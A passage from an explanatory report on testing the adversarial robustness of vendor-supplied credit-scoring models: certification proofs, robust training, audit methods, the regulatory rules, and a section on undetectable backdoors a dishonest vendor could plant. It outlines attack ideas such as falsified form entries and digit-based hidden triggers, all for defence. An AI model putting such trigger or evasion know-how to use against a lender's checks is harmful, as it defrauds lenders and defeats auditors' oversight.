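where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and the length of a change is its straight-line distance. The reason is that a small change to the application moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of refusals can't change much, whatever the model looks like inside.

On the invented scorecard, noise of one unit per form entry typically moves the score by about 10.8 points. An applicant 13 points short of the cut-off is refused in about 89% of noisy copies, which gives $R\approx1.21$. The formula is exact for a linear model, so $R$ equals the distance from the application to the cut-off. For other models, the true safe distance may be longer.

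A lender can only estimate $p$ from a sample. If the model refuses 886 of 1,000 copies, the lender can be 99% confident in a distance of about 1.1. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and each proof takes many runs of the model. Smoothing works with any type of model, including tree ensembles, but the noise obscures useful information and can lower accuracy. An application near the cut-off may also pass with one random draw of noise and fail with another.

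The guarantee applies only if the lender makes its real decisions by majority vote over noisy copies. A vendor's noise test uses similar calculations, but it proves nothing about a model that the lender runs without noise.

### Limiting the number of changed features

A related method hides features at random instead of adding noise. Each vote uses only $k$ of the model's $d$ features. If an applicant changes $r$ features, the votes that don't use any of them stay the same, and their share is

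$$\binom{d-r}{k}\bigg/\binom{d}{k}.$$

If each vote uses five of the 46 features and an attacker changes two features, 79% of the votes use neither changed feature. The attacker can influence at most the other 21%, so a refusal is safe if more than 71% of the votes were originally for refusal. This holds however large the two changes are, so it suits false statements on a form better than a distance limit does. But if all 16 changeable features in the overdraft model could change, only 10% of the votes would be unaffected and no refusal would be safe. Votes based on five features are also likely to be less accurate than a model that uses all 46.

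The same type of guarantee is possible for an ordinary tree ensemble without voting. The integer programme can find the smallest number of features an attacker must change, and Veritas can limit its search to changes in at most $k$ features.

### Evidence from credit data

Published proofs for credit models are scarce. Ghamizi and colleagues tried Kantchelian and colleagues' exact method as an attack on HELOC, a dataset of home equity credit lines. HELOC has half as many features as the bank's overdraft data, and each of its rules links at most two features. The method had produced no valid attacks after 20 hours.

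An exact method proves something only when it finishes, so the unfinished run isn't evidence that the model was safe. The result is also from 2020, and the implementation may have differed from the original, because the paper describes the method as using a SAT solver, which works on logical formulas, while the original used an integer-programming solver.

Baviskar argues that provable guarantees often scale badly to tables with many features and mixed rules, which limits their use in finance. The HELOC experiment fits that view, but the difficulty of the proof depends on how many features the applicant controls. If a lender confirms most entries from independent sources, the applicant may control so few features that the lender can score every combination of their values.

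Niewzwaag and colleagues measured robustness only with attacks, although they could have used the linear formula to compute a worst-case bound for their logistic regression with little extra work.

### What robust training costs

If too many refusals are unsafe, the vendor can train the model differently. Chen and colleagues also verified boosted trees trained with a method that assumes, at each split, that an attacker will push records near the threshold to the wrong side. The last column shows how much this training increased the smallest successful change, as measured by exact verification.

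| Data | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after robust training | Increase in smallest successful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 76.0% | 70.9% | 3 times |
| Forest types | 87.7% | 84.7% | 1.6 times |
| Web spam | 99.2% | 98.3% | 20 times |
| Diabetes | 77.3% | 78.6% | 2.3 times |

The apparent improvement on the diabetes data is only two records out of 154, so it may be chance. The loss on the particle physics data is real, because the test set had 500,000 records. If a lender with 100,000 applications lost as much accuracy, it would make about 5,000 more wrong decisions to stop perhaps 50 attacks. Some of those decisions would cost much less than a stolen loan, but the lender would still need a good reason to accept the extra errors.

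Robust training can also make a model more vulnerable to changes it wasn't trained on. Kantchelian and colleagues trained their boosted trees on images with up to 28 altered pixels. The new model made no more errors on ordinary images and was much harder to fool by changing a few pixels, but it was easier to fool with small changes spread over many pixels. The equivalent in lending would be a model that isn't fooled by one large lie about income but approves an applicant who exaggerates every entry slightly.

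Requiring the model to be monotone may be a simpler option. It makes the largest possible gain easy to calculate, though it doesn't necessarily reduce that gain. If borrowers with higher incomes do repay more often, the requirement should reduce accuracy only slightly.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a particular model, cut-off and set of changes. The next table uses the invented scorecard again, allowing each form entry to change by up to half a unit, and shows what happens if one of the assumptions is wrong.

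| What the proof missed | Highest reachable score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 616 |
| Stated income can move by 1.5 units | 624 |
| A false entry in the credit file adds 5 points | 621 |
| A blank entry for time in job adds 8 points | 622 |

The last row involves the code that turns an application into features. Suppose the applicant's time in the job is two units below average, and the software replaces a blank answer with the average. Leaving the answer blank then raises that feature by two units, four times the change the proof covers. A mathematically correct proof could fail to cover this case because it starts from the features, not the form. The lender can close the gap by adding "blank" to the list of possible answers and rerunning the feature code.

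Rounding can cause a similar gap between the verified model and the real one. Naik and colleagues rounded the values in their trees to three decimal places. With 100 trees, the rounding errors could in principle change the difference between two outputs by 0.1. On two datasets, the researchers were looking for differences as small as 0.05, which is half that error.

A proof about the score also doesn't cover what employees do with it. If they can overrule a refusal, as at BGL BNP Paribas, an applicant who can't reach the cut-off by stating a false income might still use it to persuade an employee to approve the loan.

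Later changes to the system can also invalidate a proof. If the lender lowers its cut-off from 620 to 615, the applicant's 616 becomes an approval although the model hasn't changed. If the vendor retrains the model, the weights or trees change and the lender needs a new proof. Each new proof takes one sum for a scorecard but could take hours of computing for a large tree ensemble.

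## How a lender can check a vendor's robustness claim

A lender that has a scorecard's weights can calculate a worst-case bound with one sum. If the vendor withholds the weights, the lender may have only a report that the model withstood an attack-based test. The lender can still judge how much to trust that report by checking what the vendor tested and how well the test detects real weaknesses.

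### Confirm that the vendor tested the deployed model

A vendor might test a model in March, retrain it in May and deliver it in June with the March report attached. If the lender receives the model as a file, it can rule this out by comparing the hash in the report with the hash of the file it runs. A hash is a short string that a standard algorithm computes from a file, and changing a single weight in the model changes the hash.

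If the vendor hosts the model, the lender has to check that the live model behaves like the tested one. It asks for the applications used in the test and their scores, runs the applications through the live system and compares the scores. Matching decisions are much weaker evidence, because two quite different models can agree on most approvals. If 300 randomly chosen applications all get matching scores, the lender can be 95% confident that the two models score fewer than 1% of similar applications differently.

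The lender should replay the original forms and credit files, not the features calculated from them, because an attacker's application goes through the whole system, including the code that fills in blank answers. A vendor that tested only the model has not tested that code.

### Agree on the attacker before seeing any results

*FraudBench* found only a handful of valid successful attacks on a model under one way of enforcing the rules for valid attacks, but thousands on the same model under another. If a lender lets the vendor choose the rules after the test, it can't tell whether the vendor chose the ones that let the model pass.

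*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, describes attackers by whether they can query the model before the final attempt, how much each response reveals, and the quality and quantity of their starting data. A lender could use the same criteria to define several attackers.

| Attacker | Responses before the final application | Starting data |
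|---|---|---|
| First-time applicant | None | Public loan records |
| Persistent applicant | Three decisions | Public loan records |
| Broker | 50 quotes with prices | Thousands of earlier quotes |
| Dishonest employee | 50 scores | The lender's own loans |

For each attacker, the agreement also needs to state which changes are allowed, including the range of every applicant-controlled feature, the entries the lender verifies and the formulas that link features. It should also define a successful attack. Only changing a refusal to an approval costs the lender money, but some tests also count the reverse.

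A test can also look stronger than it is if it is compared with an attack that had less information. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with an older one in this way. When the researchers gave one of the older attacks a substitute model to work with, the result overturned the newer paper's claim that its attack was better. A vendor that says its test beats a standard attack should therefore show that both had the same access.

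### Run the test on deliberately weak models

Next, the lender can run the vendor's test on a model whose weaknesses it knows. It can build one by adding a flaw to a simple model of its own. In the examples below, the applicant scores 607 against a cut-off of 620, states an income of 29,000 and asks to borrow 10,000. Each flaw in the table's first four rows adds 15 points, enough for approval.

| Planted flaw | Test likely to miss it |
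|---|---|
| Points for a stated income above 32,000 | One that follows gradients |
| Points only if income is above 32,000 and the amount is below 9,000 | One that makes a single change at a time |
| Points for an amount between 8,900 and 9,000 | Random changes or a search with large steps |
| Points for leaving time in job blank | One that starts from the features, not the form |
| Probabilities scaled so that they round to zero | One that follows gradients |

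Suppose a noise test for the third row draws amounts evenly between 5,000 and 10,000. Each draw has a 2% chance of landing in the right band, so a test with ten draws misses it about 82% of the time.

A test that misses a planted flaw might miss the same kind of flaw in the real model. Finding all five planted flaws is encouraging, but it shows only that the test can find flaws like these. If the vendor runs the test on its own computers, the lender should send the weak models and an ordinary one without saying which is which, so that the vendor doesn't search harder in the models it knows are weak.

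The lender also needs a model that it knows to be safe. The easiest one to build uses only the credit file. If the allowed changes can't alter the file, they can't change the score, so any successful attack in the test results must be a mistake, probably because the test altered a feature that the applicant doesn't control.

The results themselves can also reveal a weak search for attacks. Giving the attacker more queries, larger allowed changes or more informative responses should never lower the best possible success rate, because an attacker can ignore whatever doesn't help. Suya and colleagues found a case where the published methods fail this check. They improved on the best attack for systems that return scores for only the few most likely classes, but their attack still did worse than attacks that see only the final label. Researchers therefore haven't found the best method for the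 first setting. If the attack success rate in a vendor's test falls when the attacker gets scores as well as decisions, the vendor's search has also missed a better attack.

### Measure the test's power

The power of a test is the share of vulnerable applicants that it finds. To measure it, the lender needs a model whose vulnerable applicants can be identified by exact calculation, such as a scorecard or a tree ensemble with only a few changeable features. If exact calculation finds 200 vulnerable applicants and the vendor's test finds 150 of them, the test's power is 75%.

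A measured power has a margin of error. With 150 found out of 200, the true power is probably between about 69% and 80%. With 15 out of 20, it could be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

A test can also have high average power but miss most attacks of one kind. Suppose 120 of the 200 applicants need only one change and the other 80 need a combination of changes. The vendor's test finds all of the first group but only 30 of the second. Its power is 75% overall but only 38% for combinations, which an attacker with a good substitute model would look for.

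A lender that knows a test's power can use it to estimate the true number of vulnerable applicants. If the power is 0.75 and the test finds 30 vulnerable applicants among 1,000 refusals, the best estimate is 30 divided by 0.75, or 40. This estimate is reliable only if the test is about as powerful on the new problem as on the one where the lender measured it. A search that does well on a scorecard may do badly on a tree ensemble, so the lender should measure power on the same type of model.

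For an ensemble with 16 changeable features, exact calculation may never finish. The lender can instead let only three features change, score every combination of their values, and run the vendor's test on the same restricted problem. The test will probably do worse when all 16 can change, because it has far more combinations to search. Low power on three features is therefore a clear warning, but high power is only mildly reassuring.

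### Choose enough applicants, and the right ones

Many vendors would like to report that an attack never succeeded. How much this means depends partly on how many applicants they attacked. If the attack's true success rate is $r$, the chance that it fails on all of $n$ randomly chosen applicants is $(1-r)^n$. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no successes is

$$r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

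| Applicants attacked without success | Upper limit on this attack's success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit in the second column applies only to the attack tested unless the lender has measured the test's power, which is the share of vulnerable applicants it finds. If the lender knows that the test finds 75% of them, 300 failed attacks out of 300 suggest that fewer than about 1.3% of similar applicants are vulnerable. If the test finds only 10%, almost 10% of similar applicants could be vulnerable. The lender would then have to run the test on about 3,000 applicants to get the assurance that a perfect test would give with 300.

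The 300 trials have to use 300 different applicants. Making ten random changes to each of 30 applicants also produces 300 results, but if those 30 happen to be hard cases, all the results will be misleading in the same way.

On the invented scorecard, one-unit changes can reverse only refusals with scores between 602 and 619. If a tenth of refused applicants fall in that range, a random sample of 300 refusals would contain only about 30 of them, so the lender would learn more by taking all 300 from that range.

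Even a 1% limit may be too high. If the lender refuses 40,000 people a year, an attack could reverse up to 400 of those refusals. A fraud ring can also test people on a substitute model and send only those whose applications it expects to pass, so its applicants won't be a random sample.

### Add attacks the vendor did not choose

Research on image models gives good reason not to rely on a developer's own attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no tuning. When they ran it on more than 50 published models, all but one were less accurate under attack than their developers had reported, often by more than 10%.

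In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed attacks for specific defences. They broke all thirteen defences they examined, although the developers had tried to test them in the same way. If a vendor protects its model with a filter that rejects unusual applications, the test is fair only if the tester looks for changes that get past both the filter and the model.

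Ready-made tools for loan data cover only part of the problem. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares more than 200 neural networks for tabular data under attacks that respect the rules. *FraudBench* points out that *TabularBench* isn't organised around the tree models lenders use in production. For tree models, *FraudBench* relies mainly on attacks that need only the model's outputs. A lender with boosted trees could start with those attacks, a genetic search such as MoEvA2, and transfer attacks from several neural networks.

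A robustness test should also combine transfer and query attacks. Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks, which use a substitute model to choose a good starting point for queries, or use the real model's responses to improve the substitute. A vendor that runs transfer and query attacks separately hasn't tested hybrids. A patient applicant with three attempts is closer to a hybrid attacker than to a pure transfer or query attacker. They also recommend comparing attacks by running time instead of number of iterations, because a faster attack can complete more iterations in the same time and succeed more often. Lenders can give every attack the same computing time, then extend it until the success rate stops rising.

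The overlap between two tests gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose the vendor's test finds $n_1=150$ vulnerable applicants, the independent test finds $n_2=120$, and $m=90$ appear on both lists. The lender now knows of 180 vulnerable applicants. If the two tests find people independently, the total is about

$$\frac{n_1n_2}{m}=\frac{150\times120}{90}=200,$$

so about 20 remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way. But attacks tend to find the same easy cases, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The lender should therefore treat 200 as a minimum estimate, and use this method only when exact calculation isn't possible.

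*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), a study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, compared tools for explaining credit models, including open-source tools and tools from seven technology companies. Among other things, it checked whether changing the features a tool named changed the model's prediction. Some tools gave reliable answers, but none was best for every task. A similar study of robustness tests could give several vendors the same credit models, some with planted flaws, and publish the power of each test. Lenders that share a vendor could split the cost.

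### Test again after every change

Each new version of the model needs a new test. A quick first check is to resubmit every altered application that succeeded against the old version. If any still succeed, the vendor hasn't fixed the problem. Even if none do, the vendor may have blocked only those examples, so the lender has to run the full search again.

A lender can make a vendor's robustness test result out of date through its own changes, which the vendor may not hear about. Lowering the cut-off brings more refused applicants within reach of approval, dropping an income check widens the range of changes an attacker can make to an application, and launching an online quote tool increases the number of queries an attacker can make. None of these changes alters the model file, so an unchanged hash doesn't show that the old test result still applies.

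### What each level of access allows

Lenders usually get one of three levels of access to a vendor's model. With query access, they can submit applications and see the results. With sandbox access, they can run as many tests as they like in a closed environment but can't copy the model. With access to the full weights, they have the model itself.

| Check | Query access | Sandbox | Full weights |
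|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the tested one | Compare scores | Compare scores, and hashes if the vendor shows them | Compare hashes |
| Query and transfer attacks | Up to the agreed limit | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Attacks that use gradients or thresholds | No | If the vendor provides them | Yes |
| Exact calculation and worst-case bounds | Scorecards only | When few features can change and the thresholds are known | When the method finishes |
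| Search for a hidden trigger | No | Only where exact calculation is possible | Only where a bound is possible |

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than black-box access. With access to a model's internals, they can run stronger attacks and work out why the model fails. They also benefit from materials such as the training data, code and documentation, which the paper calls outside-the-box access. To protect trade secrets, a developer can let auditors run white-box methods on the model through an interface without releasing the weights.

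The paper is mainly about large, general AI systems, which are much harder to test exhaustively than a model with a few dozen inputs. If a scorecard returns scores, a lender can work out its weights from a few queries and then calculate the bound. Queries can't prove that the model is a scorecard for every input, so the vendor still has to confirm this in writing.

For a tree ensemble, the vendor can compromise by disclosing the thresholds for the applicant-controlled features but keeping the points at the end of each branch secret. Checking all 132,651 combinations from the earlier example for each of 300 applicants would take about 40 million queries, or a little over an hour in a sandbox that handles 10,000 a second. The result is exact if the vendor's list of thresholds is complete.

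### Backdoors that ordinary tests can't find

This section has so far assumed that the vendor is honest, though perhaps careless or too optimistic. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest vendor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train its loan model. The firm delivers a model that does well on the bank's test data but contains a backdoor, a hidden way to change the decision on any application by slightly altering the applicant's data. The firm could then sell these alterations to applicants. A dishonest employee at an honest vendor could do the same.

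The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model behaves normally unless small details of the input contain a valid signature, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no one without the key can use queries and a realistic amount of computing power to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Replaying applications would therefore not reveal the change, even if the lender replayed 300 million instead of 300.

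Someone who reads the code could notice a signature check. The second construction avoids this for certain models that begin with random features, a type that lenders rarely use. Even an examiner with the weights and the training data can't tell whether such a model has a backdoor. The paper also shows that a model can be indistinguishable from a robust one although every input has a small change that fools it, so no practical test could certify the robustness of such a model.

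Proofs are still possible for the models in common use. On a scorecard, a worst-case bound covers every allowed change, including any that would trigger a backdoor. The same is true of a tree ensemble if the lender scores every combination of intervals or an exact method finishes. The theorem concerns models for which no efficient method can cover every allowed change. A lender worried about a dishonest vendor therefore has another reason to prefer a simple or monotone model.

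Loan forms also leave less room for a trigger than images do. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, whereas an income of up to 999,999 can carry only about 20 bits. A simpler secret code could still fit, such as one combination of the last three digits of the stated income and of the amount requested. There are a million such combinations, so 10,000 random test applications have about a 1% chance of hitting the right one. Rounding both entries to the nearest thousand before the model receives them removes this trigger, but the lender has to do the rounding in its own code, since a dishonest vendor could skip it.

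### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptography might also help an honest vendor. The vendor first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and ties the vendor to one set of model weights. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the lender that a calculation using those weights gave a certain result, without revealing them.

*Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports a zero-knowledge proof of accuracy for a single decision tree with 1,029 nodes. Generating the proof for 5,000 records took 250 seconds, and the proof was about 287 kilobytes. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of trees, an ensemble of 500 such trees would take about 35 hours, which is slow but feasible for a test that the vendor runs a few times a year.

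The proof's value depends on the statement it proves. If the vendor proves that its attack found no successful change, the lender can be sure that the vendor ran the attack on the committed model, but the attack may have been weak. A vendor can also prepare the model for a test set it knows in advance, so the lender should choose the test applicants after the vendor has committed to the weights.

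Proofs are better suited to confirming which model is in use. The vendor can attach them to a random sample of live scores to show that the tested model produced those scores. The vendor could also prove a worst-case bound. For a scorecard, this means proving one short sum. For a tree ensemble, the first step of Chen and colleagues' faster method is also simple enough to prove.

A proof of honest training wouldn't rule out every backdoor. In the second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, the dishonest firm uses the right data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers, so the proof would have to cover those too. For most lenders, having an outside firm examine the weights under a confidentiality agreement will be cheaper.

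### What US rules give the lender

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, April 2026) supports a lender that asks its vendor for evidence, but it gives the lender no right to receive any. Even when a vendor withholds its code, sound practice under the guidance includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and monitoring it in use. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If the bank can't wait, it can limit the model's use in the meantime, for example by capping the size of loans that the model may approve alone.

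The guidance doesn't mention deliberate attacks. It isn't enforceable either, although a footnote preserves the regulators' power to act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the new text leaves out the 2011 guidance's detailed discussion of checking code and comparing models with benchmarks, and puts less weight on validators' independence. A bank that wants its vendor to agree to such checks now has less specific wording to cite.

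In April, the OCC announced that the regulators would issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future", but there was no sign of it by early December 2026. The request wouldn't impose rules, but lenders could use it to ask for some. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, has published a separate request about its examinations of banks' information technology, as FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports.

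CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports, citing unnamed sources, that examiners have begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and to explain how they oversee vendors. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", US agencies' new term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, but a footnote leaves models that are neither generative nor agentic under the April guidance, so it adds little for an ordinary scorecard or tree ensemble.

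Some of the advice that followed is still useful to any lender that uses a vendor's model. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), another law firm's analysis, suggests that banks check whether their contracts cover notice of material changes, auditability and responsibility for losses. It also recommends having test results ready for examiners.

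The general rules on vendors may soon become looser. In September 2026, the regulators proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third-party risk, which stays in effect until they adopt a final version, according to the National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The new version would explicitly not be enforceable. It would also accept that some risks remain unaddressed, including where a bank lacks the bargaining power to change a contract, according to the same publication's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

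Under the proposal, a small lender whose large vendor refuses a proper robustness test could record the refusal and accept the risk. But banks would remain liable for what their vendors do when performing regulated banking activities, as Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes. The regulators have extended the comment period to 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

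### What EU rules give the lender

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model err. The Act doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks or name a test, so a vendor could try to meet the requirement with a weak test. But under Article 13, the system's instructions must state the level of robustness that the provider tested and that users can expect. A lender can compare that statement with its own test results.

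The EU has postponed these duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

The lender's rights under Article 25 depend on its legal role. If the lender builds its own scoring system with a vendor's component, it is the provider, and the vendor must agree in writing to supply the information and technical access the lender needs to comply with the Act, subject to protection of trade secrets. If the lender buys a finished system, the vendor is the provider and the lender has no such right. The lender could become the provider by putting its own name on the system or substantially modifying it, but it would then be responsible for meeting Article 15 itself.

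The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives banks stronger rights against technology vendors. For services that support critical or important functions, the contract must give the bank, or an outside firm it appoints, the right to access, inspect and audit the vendor. The vendor must also report developments that could materially affect its service, which could include retraining a scoring model. If an audit would affect the vendor's other customers, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance, and a sandbox might be reasonable.

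DORA deals with digital services in general and doesn't state that a right to inspect includes a right to the model's weights. A hosted scoring service probably counts as a digital service, but a model that the vendor delivers once as a file may not. Some consumer lenders that aren't banks also fall outside the law. These lenders and US lenders can copy DORA's terms into their own contracts, but they have to negotiate the terms before signing.
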